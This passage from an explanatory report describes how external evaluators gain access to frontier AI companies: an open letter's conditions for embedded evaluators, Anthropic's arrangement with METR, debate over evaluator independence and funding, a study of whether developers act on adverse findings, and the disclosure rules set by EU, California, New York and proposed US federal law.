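AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, tries to reduce this dependence. It asks all leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, on these conditions:

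- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not tie payment to the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation and lets them make their disagreements public.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process has a time limit and may protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
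- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff in private.

The letter notes that the heads of several AI companies had already called for embedded evaluators. Its signatories include the chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which test models from outside, and Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI. The signatories describe embedding as a complement to public disclosure and broader access for researchers, not a replacement.

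In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October it announced that it had started giving such access to a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, although it can require some redactions.

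OpenAI has taken a smaller step, a pilot with the evaluation group Apollo Research. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes the pilot as a first step towards an embedded evaluation.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also says that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. If much of that work involves Claude, the partnership would not meet the letter's first condition.

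Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is weak, because a bank can't remove its supervisor.

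The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it fits the record less well. In 2026 METR called the evidence in one risk report inadequate, said much the same of another, and suggested that models might have crossed a warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews that the risk was low. This agreement is consistent with the risk being low, but also with METR finding it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion.

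A second evaluator with different ties would help distinguish between these explanations, as would tests that others can repeat. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Independent funding is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay for their own audits below level 3 but not at or above it, although they call for urgent work on alternatives at every level. Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator, much as a conference chooses its reviewers. They would then pay for the evaluation without being able to reward the evaluator for a favourable result.

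### Whether companies act on outside findings

Access and independence achieve little if developers ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public signs that developers had responded. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk.

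For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments documented some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a significant finding, because a developer that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies may also have good security reasons not to describe a fix. But outsiders can't tell a silent fix from no fix, so the figure is a fair measure of how often the public can't confirm that an evaluation had an effect.

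Artifact evaluation handles this better on a small scale, because the same reviewers can check an artifact again after its authors repair it. An AI evaluator could similarly give the developer a deadline, repeat the test on the revised model, and publish both results. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

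### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires some disclosure about tests for severe risks, but it gives the public little help in re-running them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories also commit to having independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no qualified evaluator. They must tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored their tests and how they elicited the model's abilities, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator could learn a good deal from this information, but the public gets at most a summary.

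California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by reporting that there was none. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

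New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, which is close to what an artifact appendix provides. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53.

None of these rules targets ordinary capability scores, so the hypothetical developer could advertise its 72% in all three places without publishing the harness, the settings or any item-level results.

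Federal law may change this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the proposed FRONTIER Act, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December on three proposals in Congress that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR's team, they would not need the company's invitation, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.
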